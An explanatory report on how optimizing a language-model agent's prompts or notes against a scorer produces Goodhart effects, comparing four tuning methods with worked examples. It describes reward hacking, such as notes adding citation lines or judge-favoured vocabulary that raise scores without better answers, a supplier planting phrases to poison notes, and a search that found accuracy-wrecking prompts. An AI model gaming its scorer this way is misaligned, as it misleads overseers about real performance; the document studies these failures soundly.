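# Goodhart effects when an agent's notes are optimized against a scorer

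## What does it mean to optimize an agent's notes against a scorer?

A language-model agent is a program that gives tasks to a large language model and lets the model act on them, usually through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers can try to improve the agent at some kind of work by training the model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. They can also keep the weights fixed and change the text the model reads before it starts, such as its system prompt, a list of lessons from earlier tasks, or a playbook of strategies. People used to write this text by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have also used language models to rewrite it based on how the agent's answers score.

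In this report, *notes* are any such text that persists from task to task and steers a model whose weights stay fixed (a *frozen model*). An old worry about tuning notes this way is that the process keeps whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't make the agent better.

### The loop

Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers' questions about refunds. One turn of the loop goes like this:

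1. The frozen model reads a question together with the current notes, and answers it.
2. A scorer grades the answer. The scorer may be an answer key, a set of unit tests, a check built into the environment (did the right amount reach the customer?) or another language model. A scorer that works by rule or program is a *verifier*; a language model in the same job is a *judge*.
3. An *optimizer model* reads the question, the attempt and the score, often with a line or two on what went wrong, and works out a lesson. It can be the frozen model itself under different instructions.
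4. The optimizer model turns the lesson into an edit: a new line in the notes, a changed line or a deletion.
5. The frozen model meets the next question with the edited notes.

An agent with weights $\theta$ and notes $N$ answers a question $x$ with $y = M_\theta(x, N)$. The answer receives a score $s = S(x, y)$, and the notes are then updated to $N' = O(N, x, y, s)$, while $\theta$ stays fixed.

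Many methods add a selection step. The optimizer model proposes several versions of the notes, the scorer grades the answers that each version produces, and the version with the best score is kept. The score then affects both what the optimizer model reads and which version is kept. Careful experimenters split their tasks into a *search set*, whose attempts the optimizer model reads; a *validation set*, used only to choose between versions; and a *test set*, used for neither.

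Some 2026 studies let the optimizer model rewrite tools and control code as well as text. Everything in an agent except the model's weights is usually called the *harness*, and a result about a whole harness may not apply to notes alone.

### Notes in the place of weights

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's prompts $\Pi$ and weights $\Theta$ as a pair of learnable parameters, $\langle \Pi, \Theta \rangle$. The optimization problem is to find the pair with the highest expected score over a distribution of tasks. The paper's prompt optimizer, also called GEPA, holds $\Theta$ fixed and searches over $\Pi$. Notes are parameters in this sense because they carry over from one task to the next and the search changes them in whatever way raises the score.

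Some methods push the analogy further and treat written feedback as a "textual gradient", the verbal counterpart of the signal a training algorithm uses to decide which way to move each weight. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the optimizer model false answer keys while tuning a system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with made-up operators. If the feedback worked like a gradient, the wrong labels should have sent the search the wrong way, but test accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks.

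Their explanation is that this kind of tuning mostly finds general instructions (reason step by step, don't answer "unknown", stay within the length limit) and rarely draws a lesson from any one question. False labels did hurt results in one exploratory comparison, on arithmetic, where the labels were also used to choose between candidate prompts. Five runs per configuration is thin evidence, but the result fits the idea that much of the score's effect comes from filtering candidates.

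### Why people tune notes at all

The first reason to optimize notes instead of weights is that it can take fewer attempts and less money. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes weights by comparing groups of attempts at the same task, by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), the Youtu-Agent team at Tencent put the cost of learning from 100 maths problems at about $18, compared with $10,000 or more for reinforcement learning on models with 32 billion parameters.

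The dollar comparison needs a caveat because the frozen model in the $18 run was far larger and already solved 80.0% of the 2024 AIME (an American school maths competition) without notes. Notes raised its score to 82.7%, while one of the $10,000 runs raised a small model's score from 29.6% to 67.0%.

Access also matters, since the companies behind many of the strongest models don't let customers change the weights. Dynamic Cheatsheet (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) only requires sending text to a commercial model and reading its reply. People can also read notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that text can quickly be updated with new knowledge and shared by several models.

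Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a team can also compare versions of its notes and go back to an old one. Wahi cautions that readable notes do not make an agent's behaviour predictable, because one added line can change it a great deal and a long addition may change almost nothing.

### The scorer and the goal

The shop's *intended goal* is for customers to get the right answer under its refund policy, but the loop has access only to the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses $r^{\star}$ for what the developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy they can compute. It describes the proxy as a lossy compression of the goal, which means many different behaviours end up with the same score.

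Verifiers have this problem too. A program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives a lucky guess with invented working the same mark as a valid derivation.

Optimizing against an imperfect scorer does harm only if the scorer's errors favour some answers over others and the search can reach the favoured answers. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's score. Its scores are wrong, but they still rank the answers in exactly the order the goal implies, so optimizing against it does no harm.

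Nothing in the loop guards against that. *Bad Genius* (2026) studies a model that rewrites a whole harness, including its code. It notes that the benchmark score drives the model that proposes the changes, and that the model's objective doesn't include preserving what the score should measure.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle carries the name of the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts using it as a lever of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it a *Goodhart effect* when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. For notes, that means a score which stops tracking the intended goal because something is optimizing against it. They separate four mechanisms, which often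 occur together:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The optimizer model writes twenty versions of the notes that all work equally well, and the one with the luckiest run of questions survives.
- Extremal: optimization reaches territory where score and goal no longer go together. A judge grades answers of ordinary length sensibly; the notes then push every answer to ten pages, a length at which nobody ever compared the judge's marks with a person's.
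- Causal: an intervention raises the score without going through whatever used to make high scores a good sign. Well-researched answers tend to cite the policy, so a note that reads "always add a citation line" gives every answer the citation and none of the research.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims makes use of the score. A supplier learns which phrases the shop's judge likes and plants them in its product pages, wrapped around advice to buy its own goods, and the advice ends up in the notes.

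Causal and adversarial Goodhart effects can be hard to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a causal case, since informative answers tend to be longer but selecting for length just produces longer answers. It reserves "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the proxy. If an optimizer model is merely the developer's instrument, the citation line is a causal effect. If it is an agent in its own right, which the developer has given the aim of raising the score, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the result a cobra effect, a type of adversarial effect named after the (possibly invented) story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

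The severity of Goodhart effects depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the simplest model, in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score is associated with a worse result among the top-scoring options. A scorer with a rare loophole that greatly inflates the score is probably closer to the thick-tailed case.

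### Two ways to overfit

"Overfitting" covers two failures of tuned notes, and they need different tests.

Notes *overfit the tasks* when they score well on the tasks used to tune them and worse on new tasks from the same source. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe how prompts drift that way, growing longer and gathering narrow rules. For a task about counting objects, a broad rule is to list the items one by one before counting. A narrow one is to count tomatoes as vegetables. (Fu and colleagues care mainly about harder or shifted versions of the tasks, where notes can fail even if they hold up on new tasks from the original source.)

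Notes *overfit the scorer* when they raise the score, including on new tasks, without serving the intended goal. *Reward hacking*, a term from work on training weights, is when the agent earns score through a flaw in the scorer instead of by doing the task.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Let $c$ be the share of questions that the refund agent answers correctly, and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts anyway. If the scorer accepts every correct answer, then

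$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)f.$$

The agent starts with seed notes that give $c = 0.60$ and $f = 0.05$. The optimizer model proposes two edits. Note A reads "check the policy first". Note B reads "always add a citation line", and the judge favors answers with citations.

| Notes | True accuracy $c$ | Wrong answers accepted $f$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Seed + Note A | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
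| Seed + Note B | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Selecting by score picks Note B, but customers get no more correct answers than before. Testing on new questions doesn't expose the problem, because the judge accepts citations there too and B again scores 0.75.

With $f$ still at 0.05, an honest note would have to raise true accuracy to about 0.74 to match B's score. B would still outscore Note A even if it made the agent worse, as long as true accuracy stayed above 0.47.

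Suppose there is also a Note C, which lists the answers to forty questions from the search set. On that set, true accuracy rises to, say, 0.80 and the score to 0.81, higher than B's. On new questions the list is useless, and the score falls back to 0.62. Note C overfits the tasks, which a validation set of new questions would detect, but Note B would pass the same validation.

Noise makes Note A's gain especially hard to detect. If each question is an independent draw, a score of 0.62 measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.07, which is more than the gain from A. Twenty worthless notes, each scored once on its own 50 questions, would produce a best score of about 0.75 on average by luck alone. Retesting on new questions would remove that luck but not B's advantage.

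Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found much the same thing in real systems. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, they built pools of a hundred candidate skills (pieces of instruction text). Some candidates did help, but selection by score picked the better of two about half the time, no better than chance.

Some large gains did exceed the noise, and Zeng and colleagues investigated where they came from. They audited prompts and skills that earlier methods had produced, took the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that sentence to the untuned agent. Across 27 pairings of model and benchmark, these single-sentence additions recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. When they then fixed the evaluations that allowed a shortcut, for instance by grading answers on meaning instead of surface form, the median gain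 fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

These sentences are similar to Note B. Typically the grader accepted only one answer format, so the rule raised the score by getting credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong. The worked example assumes that correct answers are never marked wrong. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. The rule is useful if another program has to read the answers in that format, but the higher score is very weak evidence that the agent got better at mathematics or spreadsheets.

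Wahi reports a case nearer to Note B from a production system. After a prompt change added vocabulary that the judge favoured, the judge's pass rate for the agent's rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change. The evidence comes from one system, described by the person who worked on it.

Optimizing notes against a scorer doesn't always produce notes that game it. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tuned only text, split into four parts, around a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, tuning the part that held rules for self-control raised success on 134 held-out tasks by 0.119. The rules were sound: don't repeat an action that did nothing, and open a closed cupboard before reaching into it. On WebShop, a shopping simulation whose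 finer-grained reward is easier to game, the optimizer accepted no edits, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that it abstains when it finds nothing real to learn. That interpretation may be too generous, because the searches ran to at most 64 attempts and a longer one might have found something to exploit.

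## How do the four main methods turn scores into notes?

Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE, Training-Free GRPO and GEPA all run the loop from the refund example. They differ in what the optimizer model reads, how much of the notes it may change at once, and whether the method tests an edit before it takes effect. All four change only the notes, which may contain code snippets, and leave the agent's tools and control program unchanged.

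As before, $M_\theta$ is the frozen model, $N$ its notes, $s$ the score and $O$ the optimizer model. At step $i$, the model reads version $N_i$ of the notes and answers question $x_i$.

### Dynamic Cheatsheet

Dynamic Cheatsheet has no outside scorer in its loop. Questions arrive one at a time, and each one takes two calls to a language model. In the *cumulative* variant the calls are:

1. The model answers the question with its memory in view: $y_i = M_\theta(x_i, N_i)$.
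2. A second call, the curator, reads the old memory, the question and the answer, and writes out the whole memory again: $N_{i+1} = O(N_i, x_i, y_i)$.

The second step has no $s$, and the curator never sees a correct answer, so it has to decide for itself whether the attempt succeeded. Suzgun and colleagues instruct it to turn correct or generally useful answers into a reusable form, fix or remove entries that were wrong or that a better method has replaced, and keep the memory short. In their experiments, one model both answers and curates, under different instructions, so in effect it grades its own work. They add that a developer could replace the curator with a chain of models and tools that check the answer properly.

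The cumulative variant has two weaknesses. It updates the memory only after answering, so anything the curator learns from a question comes too late for that question. It also loses every past answer that the curator didn't write down. The *retrieval* variant changes the order of the steps:

1. A program looks up the three earlier questions most similar to the new one, together with the answers the model gave. Call this bundle $R_i$.
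2. The curator rewrites the memory with the new question and the bundle in view: $N_i = O(N_{i-1}, x_i, R_i)$.
3. The model answers: $y_i = M_\theta(x_i, N_i)$.

The answers in $R_i$ are not labeled right or wrong, so if the model got a similar question wrong earlier, the curator treats that wrong answer as a precedent.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Early in a run of the retrieval variant, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries the possible combinations. The curator stored the program, and the model reused nearly the same code on later puzzles. The curator could rely on more than its own judgment here, because anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. Hard chemistry questions have no such check, and Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty rule stored in memory spreads to similar questions as easily as a good one.

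Both variants learn from the same stream of questions that the experimenters use to measure accuracy. The model commits to each answer without seeing the key, so this isn't cheating. But learning this way makes the order of the questions matter, and it leaves effectively no search or validation set.

### A memory that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122

The curator rewrites the entire memory at every step, so it has to copy out everything worth keeping, but large models handle long inputs much better than they write long outputs. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the curator sometimes replaced the old entries with a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved", and the entries were lost. They suggested keeping the memory in a structured store outside the model, so that the model could refer to old entries without writing them out again.

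Zhang and colleagues saw a much worse case when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the curator rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

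Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. They describe a single case and were proposing a rival method, so it is weak evidence of how often collapse happens. But it does show that the design is vulnerable, because one bad edit discarded over 99% of what sixty steps had accumulated, and no later step in the loop compares the new memory with the old one.

GEPA, roughly speaking, tests each new version of the notes and goes back to the previous one if the new one does worse. ACE, by Zhang and colleagues, instead stops any single edit from changing most of the notes. When they ran ACE with its small edits switched off, it lost about four fifths of its improvement on AppWorld's ordinary test tasks, so the small edits seem to account for much of the improvement, at least on that benchmark.

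### ACE

ACE stores its notes as a playbook of short bullets. Each bullet holds one strategy, fact or common mistake. It also has an identifier and two counters, one for how often it was marked helpful and one for how often it was marked harmful. Three roles take turns, and in the main experiments a single model plays all of them:

1. The *Generator* reads the question and the playbook and makes an attempt. It also reports which bullets it used.
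2. The *Reflector* reads the attempt, the relevant bullets and whatever evidence there is about the result. It writes down what went wrong, why, what the right approach would have been and one "key insight" to remember. It also tags bullets as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The *Curator* reads the reflection and the current playbook and writes only what the playbook lacks.
4. An ordinary program merges the result. New bullets go in under fresh identifiers, and old ones stay where they are with their counters updated.
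5. The program compares bullets by meaning, using numerical representations of their text, and removes near-duplicates. It can do this after every edit or wait until the playbook outgrows the space available.

The optimizer model now writes a small change, $\Delta_i = O(N_i, x_i, y_i, s_i)$, instead of all of $N_{i+1}$. Fixed logic then computes $N_{i+1} = \mathrm{merge}(N_i, \Delta_i)$. A bad $\Delta_i$ can therefore add a bad bullet, but it can't erase 18,000 tokens of good ones.

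The prompts that Zhang and colleagues print contain a worked example. The agent has to count the playlists in a music app that returns results page by page. Its code stops after a fixed number of pages, and the unit test fails with "Expected 23 playlists but got 10". The Reflector outputs the advice to keep requesting pages until one comes back empty, and the Curator adds this as a bullet. This is a good note because it fixes a real error that would recur in any app with pages.

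Other parts of the prompts direct the optimizer model toward the scorer as much as toward the task. The Reflector can read the unit-test results and a reference program that solves the task on AppWorld, and the correct answer on the finance questions. Because these answers won't be available later, the Curator's prompt instructs it to write content that helps the reader "create predictions that likely align with ground truth". If the answer key is right, this is a request for good advice. But if the key is wrong, or accepts only one odd way of writing a number, a bullet that teaches the error or the odd format also follows the instruction. The Reflector's list of causes to look for includes "formatting issues", and formatting rules accounted for many of the gains that Zeng and colleagues analyzed.

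The counters are weak evidence of whether a bullet helps. A bullet gets a "helpful" mark when the Reflector, having read one attempt, thinks it helped. Nobody reruns the question without the bullet to see whether the result changes. The AppWorld prompt, as printed, asks for the tags but has no field for them in its output format, so it is unclear what the counters did on that benchmark. The Curator can only add bullets. Removal is left to the clean-up program, which can filter out entries marked harmful and prune old or little-used ones when the playbook gets too long.

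Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of bad bullets by replacing the Reflector, at regular intervals, with one instructed to give harmful advice. The task was FiNER, which involves labelling figures in company filings. Final accuracy dropped by 2.2 percentage points when they did this at every fifth step, and by 11.6 points when they did it at every step, which put it below the accuracy of the model without notes. So a playbook can tolerate a fair amount of bad advice as long as most of the advice is good. This is reassuring about random mistakes but less so about a flaw in the scorer, which would push the advice in the same direction at every step.

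ACE can run offline or online. Offline, it goes over a set of training tasks up to five times, and the playbook then stays fixed for the test. Online, it works through the test questions in sequence, as Dynamic Cheatsheet does, and answers each one before learning from it.

### Training-Free GRPO

GRPO, the weight-training method from which this one takes its name, turns its comparison of attempts into a number. For a group of $G$ answers to the same question, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_G$, the *advantage* of answer $j$ is

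$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{s_j - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}.$$

Suppose two answers out of five are correct, and correct answers score 1 while wrong ones score 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct answer has an advantage of about $+1.22$ and each wrong one about $-0.82$. If only one of the five is correct, it gets $+2$ and the others get $-0.5$. Training then shifts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. When all five answers score the same, every advantage is zero, so the scores don't change the weights.

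*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* keeps the groups and scores but replaces the numerical advantage with text, called a *semantic advantage*. The notes are a list of "experiences" that starts out empty.

1. The frozen model attempts each question five times (three times in the web-search experiments) with the current experiences in view.
2. The scorer marks every attempt.
3. The same model, now acting as the optimizer model, summarizes each attempt step by step. Its prompt includes the mark and the correct answer, and asks it to explain detours and errors.
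4. If the group contains both successes and failures, the optimizer model reads the five summaries together, works out why some attempts succeeded and others didn't, and proposes changes to the experiences.
5. Once the whole batch is done, another call reads all the proposals and settles on a list of operations. Each one adds an experience, deletes one, modifies one or keeps the list as it is.

The printed prompts for the maths problems divide the last job slightly differently. The call for each question may add, modify or delete notes, and the call for the batch may modify, merge or delete them. In the maths run, each batch was all 100 training problems and the team went through them three times, so there were 1,500 attempts but only three updates to the notes.

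The rule about mixed groups has a larger effect than it may seem. If the agent solves a given question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a group of five contains both a success and a failure with probability

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5.$$

For $p = 0.5$ that is 94%. For $p = 0.8$ it is 67%, and for $p = 0.95$ it is 23%, the same as for $p = 0.05$. The notes therefore come mostly from questions that the agent sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A question that it always gets wrong contributes nothing, even though the optimizer model could use the answer key to see exactly where the mistake was.

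The same rule matters for reward hacking. If one attempt in five finds a loophole in the scorer, the group has one winner and four losers, and the optimizer model is prompted to explain what the winner did right. A loophole that every attempt used would produce no lesson, because there would be nothing to compare. This is only a prediction from the design. The maths runs scored final answers against an answer key, which leaves little room for such loopholes.

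The text also loses some of the information in the score. GRPO gives the largest weight to a lone success among failures, and that weight is a specific number. A note such as "check that the solution lies on the segment" has no numeric weight. The optimizer model may phrase it more or less firmly, and the frozen model may or may not follow it.

The prompts are meant to keep the lessons general. The final experiences must be no longer than 32 words and focus on "strategic thinking patterns, not specific calculations". Many of the 48 experiences from one maths run are general. One is to check that a geometric solution lies within the segment in question and not on its extension. In one of the team's examples, the algebra gives two possible lengths, 104 and 294, for part of a side that is 107 long, and this experience leads the agent to reject 294. Others are much narrower. One states what minimizes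 the circumradius of points on concentric circles, which looks a lot like the solution to a single competition problem with the numbers removed.

As the team describes the method, every operation takes effect without a test. They plot accuracy on the training problems and the AIME problems after each of the three updates, but they give no rule for undoing an update that makes things worse. They argue that the frozen model provides stability comparable to the penalty that keeps GRPO close to its reference model. The analogy is loose because GRPO's penalty grows as the model's answers move away from the reference, while the text version doesn't measure how far a new line in the notes has moved the answers.

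### GEPA

GEPA is the only one of the four that keeps several versions of the notes and makes them compete. Its notes are an agent's system prompts. An agent that works in stages (writing a search query, summarizing the results, answering) may have more than one. GEPA in effect divides its training tasks into a search set and a validation set. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 tasks for searching, 300 for validation and another 300 for the final test.

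The pool of candidates starts with one simple prompt, or one simple set of prompts, which the program scores on every validation task. Then the loop begins:

1. The program picks a candidate from the pool, by a rule described below, and one of its prompts to work on.
2. The agent attempts a *minibatch* of three tasks from the search set with that candidate.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each attempt together with some text about it.
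4. The optimizer model reads the current prompt, the attempts, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
5. The agent attempts the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the average score hasn't improved, the program discards the new prompt.
6. If it has improved, the new candidate joins the pool and the program scores it on every validation task.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

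The feedback text in step 3 often contains most of the information. A score of 0 on a programming task gives the optimizer model very little information, but the compiler's error message may show exactly what to fix. For HotpotQA, the feedback lists the relevant documents the agent hasn't found yet. For a test of following instructions, it lists which of the user's constraints the answer met and which it broke. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest using written explanations from human graders when available.

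GEPA tells its optimizer model to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the assistant may not have it later. Training-Free GRPO, by contrast, asks for strategic patterns. The effect of GEPA's instruction is visible in a prompt that Zhang and colleagues obtained by running it on AppWorld. Along with sensible advice about finding a user's roommates in the contacts app, the prompt includes the exact wording of a payment request for a cable bill and a rule for sorting files by date, which puts files from March in a folder called Rome, those from April in Santorini and the rest in Berlin. These look like details of individual tasks. They are probably useless on any other task but do little harm, so testing on validation tasks gives no strong reason to drop them.

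The acceptance test in step 5 is crude. If a new prompt is exactly as good as the old one, and each solves any task half of the time, the new prompt will still come out ahead on three tasks in about 34% of cases by luck. The test also uses the same three tasks that the optimizer model has just read about, so a prompt that recorded their answers would pass. Step 5 weeds out rewrites that are plainly worse before the program spends money on validating them. The more careful comparison uses the validation set.

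The rule for choosing which candidate to rewrite next is the "Pareto" part of the name (GEPA is short for Genetic-Pareto). Always rewriting the candidate with the best average tends to get stuck, because the search keeps polishing one idea. GEPA looks instead at which candidates are the best on each validation task. Here is a small case with invented scores, using the refund agent again:

| Validation question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
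|---|---|---|---|
| Late return | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damaged item | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Double charge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gift card | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Prompt A has the best score on three questions and Prompt B on one. Prompt C ties for best on two, but the program drops it because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. The program then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B is a poor prompt overall, but it contains a lesson about gift cards that A lacks, and picking B sometimes means that lesson may carry over into a later version. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would return A.

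The weakness of such a table is that each cell comes from one attempt. B may contain useful advice about gift cards, or its one success may have been luck. A lucky success affects only which prompt the optimizer model works on next, because the final choice depends on the average score, and luck is much less likely to decide an average over 300 tasks. Luck could affect the average more in the AIME experiment, which had only 45 validation problems.

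### Two routes from a score to the notes

A score can affect the notes in two ways. On the *reading route*, the optimizer model reads the score, usually along with other evidence, and writes down its interpretation of the score. On the *selection route*, a program compares the scores of different versions of the notes and keeps the higher-scoring ones, and nobody has to know why they did better.

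ACE and Training-Free GRPO use the reading route, and so does Dynamic Cheatsheet if the curator's own verdict counts as a score. GEPA uses both reading and selection. Step 4 is reading, while the acceptance test, the choice of what to rewrite and the final choice are selection. An optional extension of GEPA comes close to pure selection. It takes two candidates that share an ancestor but improved different prompts in a multi-stage agent, and puts the improved prompt from each into one new candidate. The program uses only which prompts changed and how the candidates scored, so no language model has to read anything.

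Training-Free GRPO's rule about mixed groups is a borderline case. The scores filter the attempts that the optimizer model learns from, but they are never used to choose between versions of the notes.

The difference between reading and selection matters for Goodhart effects because they let different things into the notes. Reading can carry over a lot of detail from a single attempt, such as the correct answer, the name of a failed test or the exact format the scorer required, but only if the optimizer model picks it up and writes it down. Selection uses only the scores, but it favours anything that raises them, including luck and phrases that nobody intended as advice. The false-label experiments by Melcer and colleagues are consistent with this, since the wrong answer keys did clear harm only where they were also used to choose between prompts.

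The methods also leave different evidence behind. If an ACE playbook picks up a trick for satisfying the scorer, a reflection probably explains the trick, because ACE's bullets come from reflections. But if GEPA keeps a prompt because of an accidental phrase, the only record is that the prompt scored better.

Agrawal and colleagues showed how completely the loop depends on what the score rewards. They inverted the score, so that GEPA searched for instructions that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths without changing or contradicting the task. The search used AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and produced a prompt that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into otherwise correct instructions. The prompt cut accuracy on the 2025 problems from 76% to 10%.

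Most of the replies ended with the literal placeholder from the instructions ("final answer" in angle brackets) where the number should have been. Few people would have guessed that this mixture of trivia and formatting rules would have such an effect, but the search found it by following the score. The experiment shows that a short, harmless-looking text can move results a long way in whichever direction the scorer rewards, and that the effect can carry over to new questions. It doesn't show that ordinary scorers lead to bad prompts.

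The table sets the four methods side by side.

| Method | What the optimizer model reads | What the scores select | Must an edit pass a validation test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | The memory, the question and the model's own answer (in the retrieval variant, the new question and three similar old ones with their answers); no correct answers | Nothing; the curator keeps what it believes is right | No |
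| ACE | The attempt and the playbook, plus test reports and correct answers where available | No competing versions; helpful and harmful marks can guide pruning | No |
| Training-Free GRPO | Summaries of five attempts at one question, the correct answer and the current experiences | Which questions yield lessons (only those with both successes and failures) | None described |
| GEPA | The current prompt, three attempts, their scores and the feedback text | Which prompts join the pool, which to rewrite next and which to return | Not to join the pool, which takes a better score on three search tasks; validation scores then decide what gets rewritten and returned |

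### Why three of the four do without a validation test

The main reason is cost. Zhang and colleagues found that GEPA used 204 million input tokens while tuning on AppWorld. Of these, 139 million went to scoring candidates on the 57 validation tasks, enough for 18 full passes. ACE used 39 million input tokens in total for one pass through its 90 training tasks. Agrawal and colleagues also report that most of GEPA's attempts in their experiments went to validation, and they propose smaller or changing validation sets to save money.

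A validation set also requires tasks that the optimizer model hasn't read and that have a trustworthy scorer. A developer with a few dozen such tasks may prefer to learn from all of them. An agent that learns on the job may have no scorer at all, and Dynamic Cheatsheet was built for that situation.

Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE and Training-Free GRPO do without the test, so they rely entirely on the optimizer model's judgement. They keep a lesson because it seemed right to a language model that had just read about one question or one batch of questions. The optimizer model may later revise or delete the lesson for the same sort of reason. If a lesson is slightly harmful on most questions, none of the three methods has a step that would measure the harm.

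Users can also switch off GEPA's validation set. When Agrawal and colleagues wanted fast GPU code for 35 particular programs, they gave GEPA the same tasks for searching and validation so that it could "overfit" them. This makes sense if those 35 programs are the whole job, but it would be a mistake for the refund agent, whose next customer will ask something new.

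## Do tuned notes still work on tasks they were not tuned on?

Tuned notes usually still work on new tasks, but the gain tends to be smaller than on the tasks used for tuning. In one 2026 study, tuned prompts gained 7.9 percentage points on the tasks used to choose them and 5.2 points on new ones. In a few experiments, the tuned prompt did worse on new tasks than the starting prompt.

Part of the shrinkage comes from notes that hold details of the tuning tasks, such as the forty stored answers in Note C. Some shrinkage occurs even without such details, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring notes favors those that scored well partly by luck.

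### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose an optimizer model writes 20 versions of the notes, and each version would solve exactly half of all tasks. The scorer tests each version on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$, or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. So the best-scoring version scores about 59% on average and looks 9 points better than it is. Statisticians call this excess *selection bias*.

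The table gives the average excess, in percentage points, for the best of several equally good versions with a true accuracy of 50%.

| Tasks per version | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 25.1 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

These figures are too high for most real searches because they assume independent scores. All versions usually face the same tasks, and most are rewrites of one another, so they tend to succeed and fail together. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.8, the 9.3 points become 4.2.

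Selection bias inflates the reported score but doesn't make the notes worse. If all 20 versions are equally good, the developer loses nothing by keeping the one that happened to score highest, as long as no one takes 59% as an accurate estimate of its performance.

When the versions differ, selection still helps, but less than it appears to. If the true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the scores carry the same 5 points of noise, the winner will on average look 10.9 points better than a typical version but be only 2.9 points better. Nearly three quarters of the apparent gain will disappear on new tasks.

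The remedy is to score the winning notes again on tasks that were not used in the search. This works only if the developer doesn't use those tasks to make choices. For example, trying five methods and keeping the one with the best test score turns the test set into a validation set.

### What a mathematical guarantee would need

Learning theory offers a limit on how far notes can overfit. Before seeing any tasks, somebody fixes a probability $P$ for every possible text, for instance the probability that a language model would write it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ tasks, every text satisfies

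$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(\text{notes})) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single text chosen in advance. The chance that its measured error understates its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Each text gets its own share of the permitted failure probability, $\delta P(\text{notes})$, and solving $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta P(\text{notes})$ for $\varepsilon$ gives its margin. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the guarantee covers all texts at once, including whichever one the search returns, no matter how often the optimizer model reads the tasks.

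The term $\ln(1/P(\text{notes}))$ is the text's description length, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a language model gives each token of the notes a probability of about 37%, each token costs one nat. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin for a 50-token text is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50 + 3.0}{200}} \approx 0.51,$$

and for a 1,000-token text it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000 + 3.0}{200}} \approx 2.24.$$

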